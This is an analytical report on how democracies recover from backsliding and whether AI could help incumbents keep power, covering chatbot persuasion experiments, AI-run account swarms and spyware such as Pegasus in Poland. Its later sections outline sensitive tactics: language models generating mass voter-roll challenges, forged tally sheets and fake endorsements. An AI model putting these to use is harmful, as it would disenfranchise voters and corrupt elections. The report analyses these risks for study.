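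### Five elements in eight recoveries

*State of the world 2022* (Wiebrecht, Sato and colleagues, 2023) examined eight countries that had reversed a democratic decline within the previous decade: Bolivia, Ecuador, the Maldives, Moldova, North Macedonia, Slovenia, South Korea and Zambia. The South Korean case is the impeachment of an earlier president, Park Geun-hye, who lost office in 2017.

The paper identified five recurring elements. Power changed hands in all eight countries, and in seven a united opposition worked with civil society. Mass protest was important in most of the eight. Courts, legislatures or term limits constrained the leader in five, and foreign support for democracy mattered in at least five.

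A change of power is closer to the result than to a cause, because removing a government means changing who holds power. Power changed hands in several ways. Voters removed the government in five countries, three of which had already stopped being democracies. In Ecuador, President Rafael Correa handed power to an ally, Lenín Moreno, who then reversed many of his policies. Bolivia's Evo Morales resigned in 2019 after mass protests broke out and he lost the army's support.

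Courts were decisive in some countries but powerless in others. Moldova's constitutional court ordered early elections in 2021, and parliament tried and failed to prevent them by declaring a Covid emergency and replacing one of the judges. In the Maldives in 2018, President Abdulla Yameen responded to a Supreme Court ruling he disliked by sending troops to parliament and arresting two justices. He still lost the presidential election later that year.

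Carothers and Carrier found the same unevenness when they compared Brazil and Poland with Zambia and Senegal. Judges resisted the incumbent in Brazil and, at the crucial moment, in Senegal, while judges in Poland and Zambia mostly served the incumbent. But active civic groups and an opposition with broad appeal, the two strengths Carothers and Carrier credit in Brazil and Poland, were also present in Zambia and Senegal.

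### Why a list of successes can mislead

Something that happens in nearly every recovery may also happen in nearly every failure. If nine out of ten oppositions form alliances, whatever their chances, then nine out of ten winners will have formed one, even if alliances make no difference. A researcher who studies only winners may then conclude that alliances bring victory. For this reason, Wiebrecht and colleagues warn against generalising from their eight cases.

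Kaufman compared 12 backsliding countries that became autocracies with 10 that remained democracies. The ruling party's share of seats in parliament peaked at 60% or more in eight of the 12 autocracies, but in only four of the 10 democracies. Judicial independence ended below 1 on a scale from 0 to 4 in eight of the autocracies and three of the democracies. A party with a very large majority can often rewrite the constitution and choose the judges, so large majorities and weak courts tend to occur together.

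V-Dem's 2025 brief, by contrast, concludes that parliaments can do very little once a decline has begun. The two views are compatible if a parliament's influence depends on who holds the majority. A parliament run by the president's own party is unlikely to restrain him, whereas South Korea's opposition majority could end martial law with one vote.

Hungary fits this explanation less well. In November 2025, Kaufman wrote that PiS, unlike Orbán's party, had been unable to rule out a democratic change of government. Five months later, Hungarians voted Orbán out, although his party had held two-thirds of the seats and chosen the senior judges. An incumbent can therefore lose an election even where courts are weak and the ruling party is dominant, though these conditions may make democratic breakdown more likely.

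### Attempts to force a leader out early

Some opposition tactics can make backsliding worse. In *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?*, Cleary and Öztürk compared Bolivia, Ecuador, Thailand, Türkiye and Venezuela. In their terms, moderate opponents try to limit what the leader does until the next election, while radical opponents demand his immediate removal, by unconstitutional means if necessary. Challenging a decree in court is moderate, while asking friendly judges to ban the ruling party is radical. They conclude that radical tactics hastened breakdown in Türkiye, Venezuela and Thailand, and that moderation helped democracy survive in Ecuador and, for a time, in Bolivia.

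The political scientist Laura Gamboa reached a similar conclusion by comparing Venezuela with Colombia in her book *Resisting Backsliding* (summarised in Handlin 2023). Opponents of Venezuela's president Hugo Chávez tried a coup and a general strike in 2002 and boycotted the legislative elections of 2005. These tactics failed, made them look undemocratic, and gave Chávez opportunities to take over more institutions, including the state oil company. Colombia's opposition fought President Álvaro Uribe only through elections, the legislature and the courts, which made it easier for the country's highest court to refuse him a third term.

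Handlin doubts that restraint would have saved Venezuelan democracy. Chávez won four national votes between 1998 and 2006 by margins of 16 to 26 percentage points, so he might have won whatever his opponents did. Uribe was also weaker than Chávez from the start. According to Kaufman, his support in Congress peaked at about 40% of the seats. Cleary and Öztürk note that irregular attempts to remove an incumbent are especially likely after an election defeat, so a weak opposition may be both more likely to try a coup and more likely to lose. There is good evidence that a failed coup helps the incumbent, but it is much less clear that patience would have beaten him.

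Researchers also disagree about what counts as irregular. Wiebrecht and colleagues use Bolivia to illustrate the value of peaceful protest and legal methods, while Cleary and Öztürk treat the removal of Morales as a democratic breakdown. South Korea's opposition made the radical-sounding demand that Yoon leave office at once, but pursued it through a parliamentary vote and a constitutional court. Gamboa's version fits this case better, because she considers it dangerous to combine a demand for immediate removal with methods outside the institutions.

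### Disagreement about the threat

The "regime uncertainty" that Somer and McCoy describe also divides opponents over tactics. "Cautioners", who doubt that the danger is imminent, keep to ordinary politics. "Alarmists" favour exceptional measures, such as general strikes or election boycotts. "Strategic alarmists" see the same danger but work through institutions as far as they can, partly because they think most voters aren't yet convinced of it.

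Venezuela's opposition moved between these positions for years. At first, its parties treated Chávez as a normal opponent. They ran uncoordinated candidates for the assembly that would write his new constitution, and lost badly. The coup attempt and the strike followed. In 2004, the parties said that a referendum on removing Chávez had been fraudulent, then struggled to persuade their own supporters to vote in local elections a few months later. They finally coordinated their candidates in 2015 and won a supermajority in the legislature. By then, government loyalists controlled the Supreme Court, which annulled the new legislature's laws.

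*Opposition and Resilience Strategies against Democratic Backsliding* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) attributes such delays partly to the popularity that these governments usually keep until late in the process. It advises oppositions to find new leaders, since voters in these countries often distrust established politicians. Magyar fits that advice, but Lula and Tusk had both led their countries before, so a new leader is evidently not essential.

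### Venezuela: winning the vote was not enough

In 2024, Venezuela's opposition did much of what these studies recommend. The authorities had barred its most popular leader, María Corina Machado, from running against President Nicolás Maduro, Chávez's successor. The opposition united behind Edmundo González, a little-known former diplomat, instead of boycotting the election. Senegal's opposition had won with a stand-in candidate four months earlier, after the government excluded its main leader.

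Venezuelan voting machines print a tally sheet at each polling station, and party witnesses can take a copy. After the vote on 28 July, opposition volunteers collected more than 80% of these sheets and published them online. The sheets showed González with about two-thirds of the vote. The electoral council declared Maduro the winner with just over half and never published the results for each polling station. The Supreme Court upheld his victory.

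Published local results helped protect the count in Poland. But Venezuela's electoral council announced a result that contradicted the published tally sheets, and Maduro stayed in power because the armed forces supported him. The defence minister, General Vladimir Padrino López, publicly declared their loyalty. Senior officers probably had their own reasons for supporting Maduro, including business interests and fear of prosecution under a new government. Security forces arrested more than two thousand people, by the government's own count, after the protests that followed, and González fled to Spain.

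US forces captured Maduro in January 2026. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, so even his removal did not put the winner of the 2024 vote in office.

### Türkiye: competitive elections and a jailed rival

President Erdoğan has not had to defy a national defeat. In May 2023, he beat Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, the candidate of a broad opposition alliance, by about 52% to 48% in a runoff. Somer and McCoy think the alliance damaged its credibility by presenting itself sometimes as an ordinary electoral pact and sometimes as a movement to save democracy. *A Long Battle* (2025) adds that Turkish opposition parties have relied mainly on elections, have struggled to join forces with street protest, and have not developed a new programme. Corrales argues in *The Pushback Era* that broad coalitions can succeed without ideological unity, but they may still need to agree on their purpose.

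Erdoğan's opponents could still win elections. Kılıçdaroğlu's party, the CHP, finished first in the 2024 local elections. In March 2025, police detained Ekrem İmamoğlu, the CHP mayor of Istanbul and its expected presidential candidate. A court jailed him pending trial on corruption charges, which he denies. Presidential candidates must have a university degree, and Istanbul University had annulled his the day before he was detained.

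The Turkish government says its courts are independent, but Kaufman reports a judicial independence score of 0.14 out of 4 for Türkiye by 2022. The case removed Erdoğan's strongest rival from normal political life, although prison does not always end a challenge. Zambian police arrested Hakainde Hichilema for treason in 2017, and he won the presidency four years later.

### The conditions in six countries

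| Condition | Brazil 2022 | Poland 2023 | Hungary 2026 | South Korea 2024 | Venezuela 2024 | Türkiye 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes decide who governs | Present: independent electoral court | Present: published local results | Present: party representatives watched the count | Present: Assembly's vote was binding, and a new election followed | Absent: council ignored tally sheets | Partial: real contests, but a leading rival in jail |
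| Courts or legislature restrain the leader | Present: Supreme Court resisted Bolsonaro | Partial: captured courts, but PiS could not amend the constitution | Absent: Fidesz had a supermajority and chose top judges | Present: both acted against Yoon | Absent: loyalists controlled both | Absent: weak courts and a pro-Erdoğan majority |
| United opposition with broad appeal | Present: alliance reached the centre-right | Present: three lists agreed to govern together | Present: smaller parties made way for Tisza | Present: 18 members of Yoon's party joined the vote | Present: one agreed candidate | Partial: broad alliance, unclear purpose |
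| Independent media and civil society | Present: critical press and civic campaigns | Present: private television and years of protest | Partial: outspent, but free to campaign | Present: broadcasters and crowds defied the decree | Partial: censorship, but volunteers collected tallies | Partial: protests continued, but government allies dominated the media |
| Soldiers and officials refuse to help the leader | Present: army and air force chiefs refused | Present, but barely tested: no known request to the army | Present, but barely tested: Orbán conceded | Partial: commanders obeyed, some officers held back | Absent: armed forces backed Maduro | Absent: police and judges acted against his rival |
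| Foreign pressure | Present: US warned against a coup | Present: EU withheld funds | Partial: EU withheld funds, but Orbán kept his course | Absent: the vote came within hours | Present: many governments rejected the result | Partial: criticism, but few penalties |

The marks are judgements, and six cases are too few to establish a general rule. But a single case can show that a condition is not strictly necessary or not enough. Hungarians removed Orbán without independent courts, and South Korea's legislators defeated the decree before foreign governments could do much. In Venezuela, Maduro kept power despite a united opposition and strong foreign pressure.

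In all four successes, votes decided the outcome and the armed forces did not keep the loser in power. Venezuela lacked both conditions. The pattern is partly true by definition, since a leader who ignores a defeat with the army's support has not been removed. But it suggests that studies of opposition tactics miss something important if they end at election day.

### What an incumbent has to do to remove each condition

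One condition that recoveries share is an election the opposition can win. An incumbent who would otherwise lose has to change what voters believe or how their votes count. He can use propaganda, redraw districts, keep rivals off the ballot or falsify the result.

Independent media, civic groups, protests and opposition alliances depend on people being able to inform and organise one another. A leader who wants to remove these conditions has to stop people from doing this, for example by buying broadcasters, cutting off funds or arresting organisers. He does not have to change anyone's mind about the government if its critics cannot find each other or agree on a candidate.

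A leader who wants to cancel an election, ignore a court or stay in office after losing needs the people who carry out orders to obey. They include soldiers, police, prosecutors, judges and election officials. Courts and legislatures depend on these people too, because a ruling or a vote restrains a leader only if officials act on it.

An incumbent has little control over foreign pressure, but V-Dem finds that it helps only where a country already has strong democratic forces of its own. He can therefore reduce the effect of that pressure by weakening those forces.

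These tasks overlap, because falsifying a count requires obedient election officials and jailing a rival requires a cooperative judge. Obedience can also make up for failure at the other two tasks. In 2024, Maduro failed to persuade most voters or to stop volunteers from collecting the tally sheets, but he stayed in office because soldiers and police continued to obey him.

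## Could AI let an incumbent win an election it would otherwise lose?

Nicolás Maduro depended on soldiers because he had lost the vote. An incumbent who used AI to win the vote would not need soldiers to defend a false result. He could try to change voters' minds, or he could change who votes, who runs and how officials count the votes. Researchers have tested persuasion in large experiments, but most of the evidence on the other methods comes from governments that did not use AI.

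### What chatbots achieve in a conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. Nearly 77,000 adults in the UK chatted with one of 19 language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, about one of 707 political issues. The chats lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with a control group, models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. A month after people chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

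The model's training mattered more than its size. Two versions of GPT-4o, of about the same size, differed by 3.5 points, while the researchers estimated that ten times more computing power would add only 1.6. They also improved a small, freely available model by generating at least twelve replies at each turn and sending the one that a second model rated most persuasive. The small model then matched the older GPT-4o, although the model choosing the replies was also a version of GPT-4o. This suggests that neither an incumbent nor the opposition would necessarily need the best AI system.

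Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Governments hold personal data that their opponents lack. Such data could help a government decide whom to contact, but in these experiments it did little to make the argument itself more convincing.

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. They published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Harris one moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. About a third of the effect lasted a month, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. David Rand,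 one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", though larger than that of a typical campaign advertisement.

The effect was about three times as large in Poland. In the two weeks before the first round of the May 2025 presidential election, more than 2,100 Poles talked to a chatbot supporting either Rafał Trzaskowski of Civic Coalition or Karol Nawrocki, who was backed by PiS. The chatbot moved supporters of the other candidate by up to 10 points, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). When the researchers stopped it from citing facts, the effect fell by 78%.

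Rand thinks the American effect was smaller because voters there already knew a great deal about both candidates. People who have heard more arguments respond less to new ones, he says in 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. If he is right, a leader who has governed for ten years would gain little from a chatbot that praised his record, but might gain more from one that attacked a challenger who was new to voters.

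### AI against professional persuaders

Governing parties already employ people to win over voters, so AI should be compared with good human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared it with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's views by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm were also less persuasive than AI. None of the 318 estimates for individual laypeople and debaters was higher than the average for AI.

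AI's advantage came from the amount it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters. AI made an average of 37 factual claims per chat, more than anyone could recite on a doorstep or at a village meeting, so its advantage may be smaller there.

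Participants were poor at noticing false claims. They were about as likely to think their partner had made things up whether few or many of its claims were false. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to invent information, and it became no more persuasive. These results suggest that lying gives little advantage over a good factual case. But an incumbent with a bad economic record may not have one, and invented statistics could serve him nearly as well.

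Most of the effect had faded five to ten months after the chats. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Why voters are harder to reach than participants

The participants in these studies had signed up for paid surveys, and they heard one side of the argument at a time. In Lin's experiments they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In a real campaign, voters can ignore the message or stop after one reply, and they may also hear the opposite case from a friend, a newspaper or the other party's chatbot.

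For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) bought advertisements on Meta's platforms offering people a dollar to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages. They estimated that showing the same advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes.

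They also calculated that chatbots would cost between $48 and $74 for each vote gained, compared with $100 for video advertisements. The comparison favors chatbots by assuming that they would work as well in real life as in a survey, while video advertisements would keep only 1% of their survey effect. The median estimate from the twelve experts they consulted was 14%. At that rate, a vote gained through video would cost about $7, far less than one gained through chatbots.

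Chatbots have improved since then. Chen and colleagues found them about as persuasive as campaign advertisements, while *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found newer models more persuasive than advertisements. But even a more persuasive chatbot can only persuade people who talk to it.

An incumbent has ways around this problem that an ordinary campaign lacks. Hungary's government sent messages to people registered for public programmes. A government could go further and put a chatbot that defends its record inside a tax or benefits service that people have to use. It could also press an AI company to bias the answers of a chatbot that millions of people already use in the government's favour. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that build persuasive AI could gain political power by deciding which positions their models promote.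 Outsiders could detect a crude bias by asking the chatbot the same questions about each party, but a subtle one would be harder to prove.

Nobody knows what months of such conversations would do. The effect might grow as people came to trust the chatbot, or shrink once they had heard its arguments. The experiments mostly measured single conversations, so they may understate the influence of an assistant that people use every day.

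### How much persuasion would have saved Bolsonaro?

The experiments measure changes in support on a scale, rather than votes. Someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 30 out of 100 will probably still vote against him. Futurism reports that about one in 25 participants in the American experiment changed which candidate they said they would vote for, but people may not vote the way they say they will right after a chat.

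A simple calculation shows what an incumbent would need. Suppose that he reaches a share *r* of voters, that a net share *s* of those voters switch to him from his opponent, and that a fraction *p* of the switches last until polling day. Each switch takes one vote from the opponent and gives one to the incumbent, so the margin changes by:

Change in margin = 2 × *r* × *s* × *p*

Bolsonaro lost Brazil's 2022 runoff by 1.8 percentage points, so *r* × *s* × *p* would have had to exceed 0.009 for him to win. The table uses an illustrative figure of 3% for the share of voters he reached who would have switched. The values of *p* are also illustrative and are based on how long shifts in attitude lasted in the experiments.

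| Timing of the conversations | Switches that last (*p*) | Share of voters he would have to reach (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| Just before polling day | All | 30% |
| A month before | One third | 90% |
| Ten months before | 14% | More than 200%, so impossible |

In Brazil, 30% of those who cast a valid vote is about 35 million people. At the five cents per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid, the computing for one conversation with each of them would have cost less than $2 million. Getting that many people to talk about politics with a chatbot in the last days of a campaign would have been much harder. If every voter had seen an offer like the one on Meta and responded at the same rate, the margin would have moved by about 0.05 points.

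The result depends heavily on *s*. Most Brazilians had firm opinions about both Bolsonaro and Lula, so 3% may be too high. At 1%, Bolsonaro would have had to reach 90% of voters even if every switch had lasted. Lula's campaign could also have used chatbots, and *s* counts only the net gain. If both sides had reached similar numbers of voters with equally good systems, their efforts might largely have cancelled out. An incumbent is more likely to gain from persuasive AI if he can keep his opponents from using it or from being heard.

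### Networks of AI-run accounts

AI can also reach people who would never open a political chatbot, by joining conversations they are already having. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes "swarms" of AI-run social media accounts that pursue a common goal with little human supervision. Each account has its own identity, memory and style, and adjusts to how people respond. Platforms have usually caught fake accounts by looking for suspiciously similar behaviour, so a network whose accounts all behave differently would be harder to find.

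They see the main danger as a false impression of agreement. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and they may mistake a thousand coordinated accounts for a thousand independent people. This could help an informational autocracy such as Orbán's, which relied on seeming unbeatable. Fidesz struggled to recruit supporters to share its posts, and AI-run accounts could have shared them instead. But Hungarians could also see independent polls and Magyar's crowds, which fake accounts could not have changed.

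Earlier operations give some reason for doubt. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter during the 2016 US campaign, but one percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute the lack of effect to the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI would reduce. But the concentrated audience also suggests that producing more posts would not by itself put them in front of undecided voters. A network that could work its way into ordinary communities might do better. Schroeder and colleagues present most of the harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms are designed.

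### What campaigns have done so far

The documented cases since 2025 are mostly simpler than this. During Ireland's 2025 presidential campaign, a fake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. Krekó and colleagues report that it caused considerable confusion, but she won. In Germany's 2025 election, the far-right Alternative for Germany used AI-generated material to campaign against immigration, and Russian-backed fakes targeted other politicians. In neither country was a governing party using AI to stay in power. The clearest example of a governing party doing so is Fidesz's use of AI videos in Hungary, where it lost the election.

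Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use conversational AI to exchange text messages with voters, but they don't estimate how many votes this has changed. None of these cases shows that AI kept an incumbent in office, but a small effect in a close race would be very difficult to detect.

### Changing the rules without AI

An incumbent who can't persuade enough voters can try to change the election rules. Governments have long been able to do this without AI, and most of the methods still require officials to cooperate.

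| Method | What AI could add | Who still has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging names on the voter roll | Faster searches and many more individual complaints | Election officials or judges who accept them |
| Redrawing districts | Somewhat better predictions of how each area will vote | Usually a majority in parliament |
| Prosecuting rivals | Faster searches for possible offences | Prosecutors and judges |
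| Claiming that the opposition cheated | Realistic false recordings and documents | Officials willing to act on the claim |
| Announcing a false result | Very little | The electoral authority, and often the army |

AI's largest practical effect could be on voter rolls. A party or an official can challenge registrations in bulk by comparing the roll with other records, such as deaths and changes of address, and objecting to names that look out of date. Ordinary database software can do this, but it makes mistakes, such as confusing two people who share a name and date of birth. A language model could also search less orderly records and write a separate challenge for each voter, so a few activists could submit more challenges than an election office could check before the vote.

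The harm would then depend on whether the law requires officials to suspend voters before checking complaints against them. If it does, a large number of complaints can remove eligible voters from the roll. If voters stay on the roll until an official confirms the error, the complaints waste time but stop few people from voting. The incumbent would also need to remove far more of his opponents' supporters than his own. Stopping an opposing voter from voting changes the margin by one vote, while persuading him to switch changes it by two. Bolsonaro would have had to stop a net 2.1 million Lula voters from voting, about twice the number he would have needed to persuade.

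A party needs AI even less to draw favorable districts. Hungary's parliament needed only a large majority to redraw its map, and Fidesz lost the 2026 election despite the new districts. Better predictions could let a party spread its supporters more efficiently, but the thinner margins could also make its position more fragile. Suppose a party draws many districts in which it expects 55% of the vote against a single opponent. It wins them all in a normal year, but loses them all if 6% of all voters in each district switch from it to the opponent.

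Prosecuting a rival can matter more than either method, because it can remove the opposition's best candidate. Türkiye's authorities used police, prosecutors and a court to jail Ekrem İmamoğlu. AI might have helped them search his city's contracts for irregularities, or investigate hundreds of less prominent politicians in the same way, but they would still have needed a judge to order his detention.

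### False evidence and disputed counts

With current AI tools, Bolsonaro's supporters could have backed his claims about the voting machines with a realistic fake video of an election official altering results. It might have drawn more people into the protests after the vote. But officials who had already checked the machines and accepted the result would have had little reason to believe the video.

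False evidence would be more useful to an incumbent whose officials wanted an excuse. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that an AI swarm could gradually spread doubts about an electoral commission or the courts until the public would accept a postponed election or a rejected result. Fake endorsements from invented civic leaders could help. They give no example of a government that has done this.

AI also makes it easier to dismiss genuine evidence. In Krekó and colleagues' survey during the Hungarian campaign, 52% of people who had come across deepfake videos said they had been unsure whether a video was real. An incumbent could exploit that uncertainty by claiming that real footage of ballot-stuffing is fake.

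He could also forge documents. If the opposition published tally sheets, as Venezuela's did, he could publish thousands of fake ones with different totals, so that ordinary people could not tell which were real. Election observers could still check them if witnesses from several parties had kept signed copies, or if each sheet carried a code that was hard to forge. Forgeries might make the public less certain who had won, and so make it easier for officials to go along with a false result. Maduro stayed in power without them, so they would not have changed much for him.

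### Close elections and landslides

None of the effects measured in the experiments would have been large enough to change Hungary's result. Tisza beat Fidesz by 14.6 percentage points. To close that gap, Fidesz would have had to persuade 7.3% of all voters to switch from Tisza and keep their support until polling day. If it had reached every voter in the country and 3% had switched, as in the Brazilian example, it would still have lost by more than eight points. A larger margin also means that an incumbent would have to remove more voters from the roll to win.

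Brazil's margin was so small that many things could have reversed it, and AI could add to the advantages of an incumbent who already has public money and friendly broadcasters. It would be most useful in the last days of a campaign, when there is little time for its effects to fade or for opponents to reply.

More capable or more widely used AI could change these estimates. The sceptical case relies mainly on how few people choose to talk about politics with a campaign's chatbot. That small audience would no longer protect the opposition if most voters used an AI assistant every day and the government could influence what it told them. In the extreme case, where the assistant reached everyone and its effects lasted until the vote, 3% of voters switching from the opposition to the government would move the margin by six points. That would have been enough for Bolsonaro to win, but not for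 Orbán.

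## Could AI let an incumbent silence independent media and opposition?

An incumbent who can't win over enough voters can try to stop his critics from reaching them. Elected governments did this long before AI, mostly by legal means. AI could make it much cheaper to find out who the critics are and what they are planning.

### Silencing critics without AI

The simplest method is to buy the outlet, as Orlen did with Polska Press. A government can also keep its advertising for friendly media, as Hungary's did. A newspaper that loses state advertising can still print what it likes, but it has less money to pay reporters.

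Governments can use lawsuits and tax inspections to pressure outlets whose owners will not sell. PiS politicians, state companies and their allies filed dozens of lawsuits against *Gazeta Wyborcza*, a Polish daily critical of PiS. In 2009, Türkiye's tax authorities fined the Doğan group about $2.5 billion. Doğan owned several of the country's biggest newspapers and television channels, and Erdoğan was publicly feuding with it over its reporting. The group negotiated the fine down but began selling newspapers, and in 2018 it sold its main remaining media to a company close to Erdoğan.

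Voters can see a fine of that size and judge it for themselves, but an incumbent can use spyware secretly, at least until somebody examines the phones.

### Pegasus in Poland

Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, gives its operator hidden access to a phone's messages, files, microphone and camera. Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau (CBA) bought it in 2017, partly with 25 million zlotys from a Justice Ministry fund meant for victims of crime. Polish services used it until 2022, according to Super Express' *Raport o Pegasusie*. Prosecutors say the services used it to monitor 578 people, as reported in Antena 3's *Donald Tusk spune că israelienii din spatele programului spion „Pegasus” au avut* (2026).

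Most of those names are still secret, and some may belong to real criminal suspects. The known targets include a judge, a prosecutor who opposed political control of her profession, the mayor of Sopot and the head of an employers' organisation. Michał Kołodziejczak, a political activist, told visiting members of the European Parliament that someone had hacked his phone several times in May 2019, when he announced that he was registering a party.

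The best-documented target is Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the main opposition party's campaign in 2019. Operators monitored his phone 33 times in six months, according to the European Parliament's *Mission report following the delegation to Warsaw, Poland* (2022). A committee of the Polish Senate found that the CBA had taken 80,000 messages and the passwords for 90 online services. State television then broadcast doctored versions of his texts, with senders and recipients swapped and 19 old messages combined to look like a single email. The committee counted 500 items defaming Brejza and his family during the campaign, according to Computer Weekly's *Polish election questioned after Pegasus spyware used to smear opposition, investigation finds*. Politicians and journalists who contacted him also came under surveillance.

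Polish law required a judge to approve surveillance, but the services did not have to tell the judge that they would use Pegasus. A later inquiry by the Sejm examined four cases, including Brejza's, and found no grounds for using the spyware in any of them. Its chair, Magdalena Sroka, said officials had manipulated facts in their applications to get the courts' consent, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Komisja śledcza wskazała, kto ponosi polityczną odpowiedzialność za Pegasusa*. PiS says it used Pegasus lawfully in criminal investigations. Michał Woś, a PiS legislator and former deputy justice minister, says the courts authorised every use, which could be true even if the applications were misleading.

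The inquiry published its findings in October 2026, and the Sejm debated them on 1 December. By then, prosecutors had nine suspects, including former heads of the CBA, two other intelligence services and the police. They had also indicted Woś over the transfer of money to buy the spyware. Piotr Pogonowski, one of the former intelligence chiefs, told the inquiry that his agency had assessed the spyware's security and considered it legal, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland’s Pegasus spyware inquiry panel to notify prosecutors about ex-intelligence chiefs* (2026). The courts have not yet decided who committed crimes.

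Some of the new government's claims go beyond the public evidence. Tusk said in December that PiS had tapped his calls. Researchers had found Pegasus on his lawyer's phone, and recordings of the two men talking in 2019 later appeared in the Polish press. But Antena 3 reports that there is no public evidence of spyware on Tusk's own phone.

PiS won the 2019 election. The Senate committee called that election unfair, but the opposition controlled the Senate, and nobody has shown how many votes the smears changed. The opposition could investigate only because it had narrowly won the Senate that year. The committee could not compel witnesses, and government officials refused to testify, but it kept the subject in the news for a year and a half and reported a month before the 2023 election. Tusk's Civic Coalition made a full inquiry one of its main campaign pledges, according to The Record's *Court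 in Poland blocks inquiry into previous government’s spyware abuses*.

By then the services had stopped using Pegasus, so the opposition's victory doesn't prove that a campaign can withstand spyware. PiS had spied on several hundred people and badly harmed some of them, but the opposition parties and private television could still operate. PiS also failed to keep the spying secret, because Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found traces of Pegasus on Brejza's phone and an American news agency published the story.

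### What AI changes

Spyware gives a government the contents of a phone, but somebody has to read them. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and well over 100,000 informers in a country of 16 million people. Few elected governments could recruit on that scale or keep it secret.

Reading Brejza's 80,000 messages at ten seconds each would take one person about 220 hours, or more than five working weeks. At that rate, reading 578 phones with as many messages would keep about 70 people busy for a year. A language model could read Brejza's messages for less than ten dollars, assuming 20 words per message and an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). AI can also transcribe calls, recognise faces in video and match records about the same person across databases that spell the name differently.

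A government with these tools could search records on millions of people for anyone who had met a certain journalist or travelled to a certain protest, and only then choose its targets. But AI can only read data the government has or can get. Tax files and street camera footage are easy for a state to search, while private messages still require spyware, an interception order or a company willing to hand them over.

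Searching a whole population also produces many mistakes. Suppose a city of one million people has 1,000 protest organisers, and the software classifies 99% of organisers and 99% of everyone else correctly. It will flag 990 organisers along with 9,990 people who have organised nothing, so about nine in ten people on the list will be there by mistake. An honest court would find this list almost useless as evidence. A government that only wanted to frighten people could still use it, though it would be harassing thousands who had never opposed it.

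### Facial recognition and protest in China

The most careful evidence on whether AI surveillance reduces protest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 news reports of local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with police contracts for facial recognition. The contracts came from a search of almost three million government purchases.

They first asked whether unrest led the police to buy more of the technology. In simplified form, they estimated this equation for each prefecture, an administrative area below the province:

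Purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + local conditions + error

The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between places, and the quarter effect removes changes that affected all of China at once. Local conditions include population, income and government revenue. The estimate of β was about 0.2, with unrest and purchases both measured in standard deviations, which reflect how much each normally varies. Purchases rose mostly in the quarter after the unrest, which suggests the police were reacting to it.

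Finding out whether the technology worked was harder. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues dealt with this by using the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but is outside police control. Weather that usually went with more unrest had a smaller effect on unrest in prefectures where the police had already bought more facial recognition. Systems belonging to other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. They should have if wealth or general use of technology explained the result.

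The study is good evidence that police technology made some local unrest less likely. It can't fully separate the effect of the software from that of the high-resolution cameras police bought at the same time, and it relies on events that news outlets reported. Beraja and colleagues also say they are not claiming that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

A larger test came after their data ended. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns, and some called for Xi Jinping to step down. Police traced and detained participants afterwards, but the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions within weeks. Surveillance did not prevent protests about a policy that affected nearly everyone, although it probably helped the police stop the protesters from organising further.

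Comparisons between countries are less conclusive. In *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (2020), the political scientists Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright found that autocracies that did more to censor and monitor the internet faced less protest. Their article *The Digital Dictators* adds that the regimes that survived between 2000 and 2017 had used more digital repression, on average, than those that collapsed. But better-organised regimes may be able to carry out more surveillance, and might have survived without it. Autocracies also tended to increase torture and killings as they increased digital repression, so they were not replacing violence with technology. Most of what the three measured, such as blocking websites and shutting down the internet, does not need AI.

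### Six systems in democracies and autocracies

The technology is not confined to autocracies. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces six AI systems from idea to daily use, using audits, procurement records, leaked material and investigative reporting.

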